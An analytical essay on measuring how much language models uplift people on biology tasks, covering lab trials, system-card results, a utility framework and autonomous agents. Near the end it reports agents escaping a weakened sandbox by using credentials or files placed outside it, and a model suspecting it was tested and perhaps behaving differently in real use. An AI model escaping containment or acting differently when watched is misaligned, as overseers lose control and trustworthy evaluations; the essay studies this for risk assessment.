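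A can be too low to serve as the matching upper bound, because the testers may have prompted the model badly and a skilled operator can sometimes beat the model's own score. Laboratory work has no A, so the best available upper estimate comes from trained people with good tools. That estimate can rise as they practise, and it rises when the model improves, so a result with mid-2025 models can't be a ceiling for later ones.

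### Hardly anyone has tested experts in a laboratory

By mid-2026, researchers and companies had published about ten trials comparing people's performance on biology tasks with and without a language model. Only the Active Site and Los Alamos trials took place in a laboratory, and both recruited novices. No public trial appears to have measured how much a model helps experts, or even people with partial training, do laboratory work.

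The trials with experts tested written plans and answers instead. In 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, gave some of them GPT-4, and compared them with the rest, who had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the effect on accuracy as mild at most and not statistically significant. On a ten-point scale, experts gained 0.88 points and students 0.25. This is only weak evidence that experts get more out of a model, because chance could explain the gains. An exercise by RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without a model, but its participants used public models that sometimes refused to help, so the result partly reflects those refusals.

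Newer models have produced larger effects. In tests Anthropic published in April 2026, with 33 PhD-level biologists, those who had a model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that virology plans written with Claude Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the still older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 despite being more capable, which suggests that differences between participants had a considerable effect.

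One reason to concentrate on novices anyway is that there are so many of them. The United States has roughly 1,500 people for every biology PhD. If harmful intent is equally common in both groups, experts would account for as many successful attacks as novices only if an expert's chance of success were roughly 1,500 times as high. But an expert's chance could be that much higher on a task at which nearly all novices fail, and intent may not be equally common. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026).

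The better argument for testing experts is that they will probably be able to use a dangerous capability before novices can, because they know what to ask and can reject bad advice. A government that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would get a late warning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that specialists in the field mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts from neighbouring fields can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. The second group may therefore be the most informative to test, since they already have the manual skills that Active Site's novices lacked.

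Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, because they will be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs stricter oversight.

### Trials twice a year, with benchmarks in between

Four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running. Companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so Righetti thinks a full trial for every model isn't feasible. He proposes running trials about twice a year, with several models in each. Companies would keep using benchmarks for every release, and the trials would check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do.

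The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti puts the cost of building the Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so the trial's cost falls between those of the two benchmarks. A benchmark can be rerun on new models, but he argues that this advantage is smaller than it looks because models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. He considers staff the main obstacle, since four people worked on this trial full-time for more than a year. Companies could jointly fund trials, or government AI institutes could run them.

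A series of trials this size would be good at detecting large changes. A trial with 77 people in each group and the same 6.6% baseline has just under an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, which Righetti uses as an example of a result that would matter for policy. It would usually miss a rise half that size.

The company would still have to extrapolate from benchmarks, because any model awaiting release is newer than the models in the last trial. Extrapolation becomes guesswork once scores are close to the maximum, because a much better model may score only slightly higher. Trial results also take time to publish, and the Active Site results came out about eight months after the laboratory work began. If trials started every six months and each took eight months to report, the latest public result would concern models that people had begun testing between 8 and 14 months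 earlier. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, which would reduce this delay by recruiting new participants as new models came out.

His proposal applies only if a company can partly reverse a release. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. Companies can loosen or tighten such safeguards from one version to the next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than its predecessor, although Anthropic says the safeguards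 are as robust as before.

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its safeguards by further training, so such a release needs evidence from skilled users beforehand. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far away. Even with a closed model, tightening the filters doesn't erase advice users have already saved, so "reversible" means only that the company can limit further harm.

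Building safeguards also takes months, so Righetti wants companies to develop them before a trial shows they are urgently needed, and to think in advance about which results should trigger their use.

### What system cards publish and leave out

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

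Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological risks, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, because weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. How much a model helps experts is directly relevant to that judgement.

Anthropic had teams of experts work on two scenarios with Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes the results. A team specializing in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) wrote the report with the highest overall rating, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one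 scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the teams worked about seven times as fast with the model. But that estimate relies on people imagining how long the work would otherwise have taken, and METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them. The feasibility scores are better evidence, because graders could judge feasibility from the reports.

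Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, outsiders can see that each model does somewhat better than the last, but not how close it is to the point where Anthropic would act. A company could tune its tests to stay just below a fixed number, so a judgement based on many tests may be wiser. Anthropic could still publish examples of results that would change its decision.

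Some secrecy is easier to defend. OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that publishing specific findings could itself create a risk. The experts concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats. However, OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge. Their conclusion is therefore weak evidence of what they could have got from the model by using everything they knew.

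### Should usefulness replace the benchmark score?

For a buyer, the obvious course is to measure whether a system helps the people who will use it. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want this to become the standard way to evaluate generative AI. They define a system's utility as

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

for a particular person, goal and setting. "Before" can mean what the person could do before they ever used the system, or what they can do without it now. The second version is the uplift, J − H. Capability can also have several parts, such as the quality of a decision and how much the person remembers later.

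The choice of baseline matters when people lose skills. Suppose a doctor diagnosed 70% of cases correctly before adopting a model. A year later, the doctor gets 80% right with the model but only 65% without it. The uplift today is 15 points, but the improvement on the doctor's original performance is only 10, because the doctor's unaided accuracy has fallen by 5. An ordinary trial, which compares current performance with and without the model, would make the model look better as its users got worse at working alone. A hospital that wants to keep working when the software is down needs to know both the uplift and the improvement on original performance.

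Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 examples (25 according to another part of the paper) in which test results failed to match usefulness. In one, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised false alerts for 18% of patients, despite good results in internal tests. The examples show that the problem occurs in many fields, but they can't show how often, because they aren't a random sample of deployed systems. Several involve older prediction tools, not generative AI.

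They also object to averages, using the example of a hypothetical coding assistant that passes 89% of its tests. Its utility is 0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. Weighting the three groups equally gives an average of −0.13. If seniors make up 70% of the staff, juniors 25% and security reviewers 5%, weighting by headcount gives +0.18. The same measurements can therefore support buying or rejecting the assistant, which is a good reason to publish each group's figure and agree on the weights beforehand.

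Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that better benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because even a very hard test of finished code can't show whether the people using the model are losing their skills. They defend the expense of long trials on the grounds that failed deployments cost more, and add that simulated users could make some tests cheaper. The argument about cost is persuasive for a hospital system but much less so for a small firm choosing a writing assistant. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that simulators first need calibrating against real people and shouldn't certify a product by themselves, which fits the poor match between simulated and real patients in the Oxford trial. They also expect benchmarks to remain useful for quick comparisons and low-stakes uses.

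Their definition also applies to misuse, but there a large benefit to an attacker is a harm to everyone else. A risk assessor should therefore look for the users who gain most, whereas a buyer might count every user equally.

### When the agent has no operator

All of this assumes that a person is operating the model. An agent that acts alone has no operator to reduce its performance, so its result is A in whatever harness it runs in. If novices reach only 60% with a model that scores 90% alone, the 30-point shortfall provides no protection against an agent that can do the whole task itself. A human uplift trial can't measure what such an agent would do, so a small uplift is no reason to skip testing the agent.

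The difference is greatest for work done entirely on a computer. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic tested agents in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). An agent could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These results don't depend on an operator's skill. But Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was in a test more often than most earlier models did, so it may behave differently in real use.

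In biology, an AI agent still needs equipment, and any shortfall in the result comes from the machine rather than from a person's lab skills. OpenAI had Sequitur Research test how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out. According to Turner's extracts, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further steering once a run began. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it doesn't show what the model could do in an ordinary one. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for which results on this test would be worrying.

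There is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. For now, the larger biological risk is probably a skilled person who hands more and more of the work to an agent. The person's own mistakes no longer matter at the steps the agent does, so a trial in which people did those steps themselves will become a worse guide to the risk as more steps are handed over.

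### Matching the measure to the decision

The table pairs common decisions with the score that should carry the most weight.

| Decision | Main measure | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a system for existing staff | J with typical users | H on the same tasks, now and after a period of use |
| Paying for training or better software | J with trained users | J with typical users, to see what the training adds |
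| Releasing a closed model that novices might misuse | J with typical users, at the upper end of its interval | J with trained users, and how quickly the company can tighten safeguards |
| Releasing a model that nobody can recall | J with trained users, without safeguards | A, and what further training could add |
| Letting an agent act without an operator | A, in the harness and with the tools it will have | What it does when a task tempts it to exceed its permissions |
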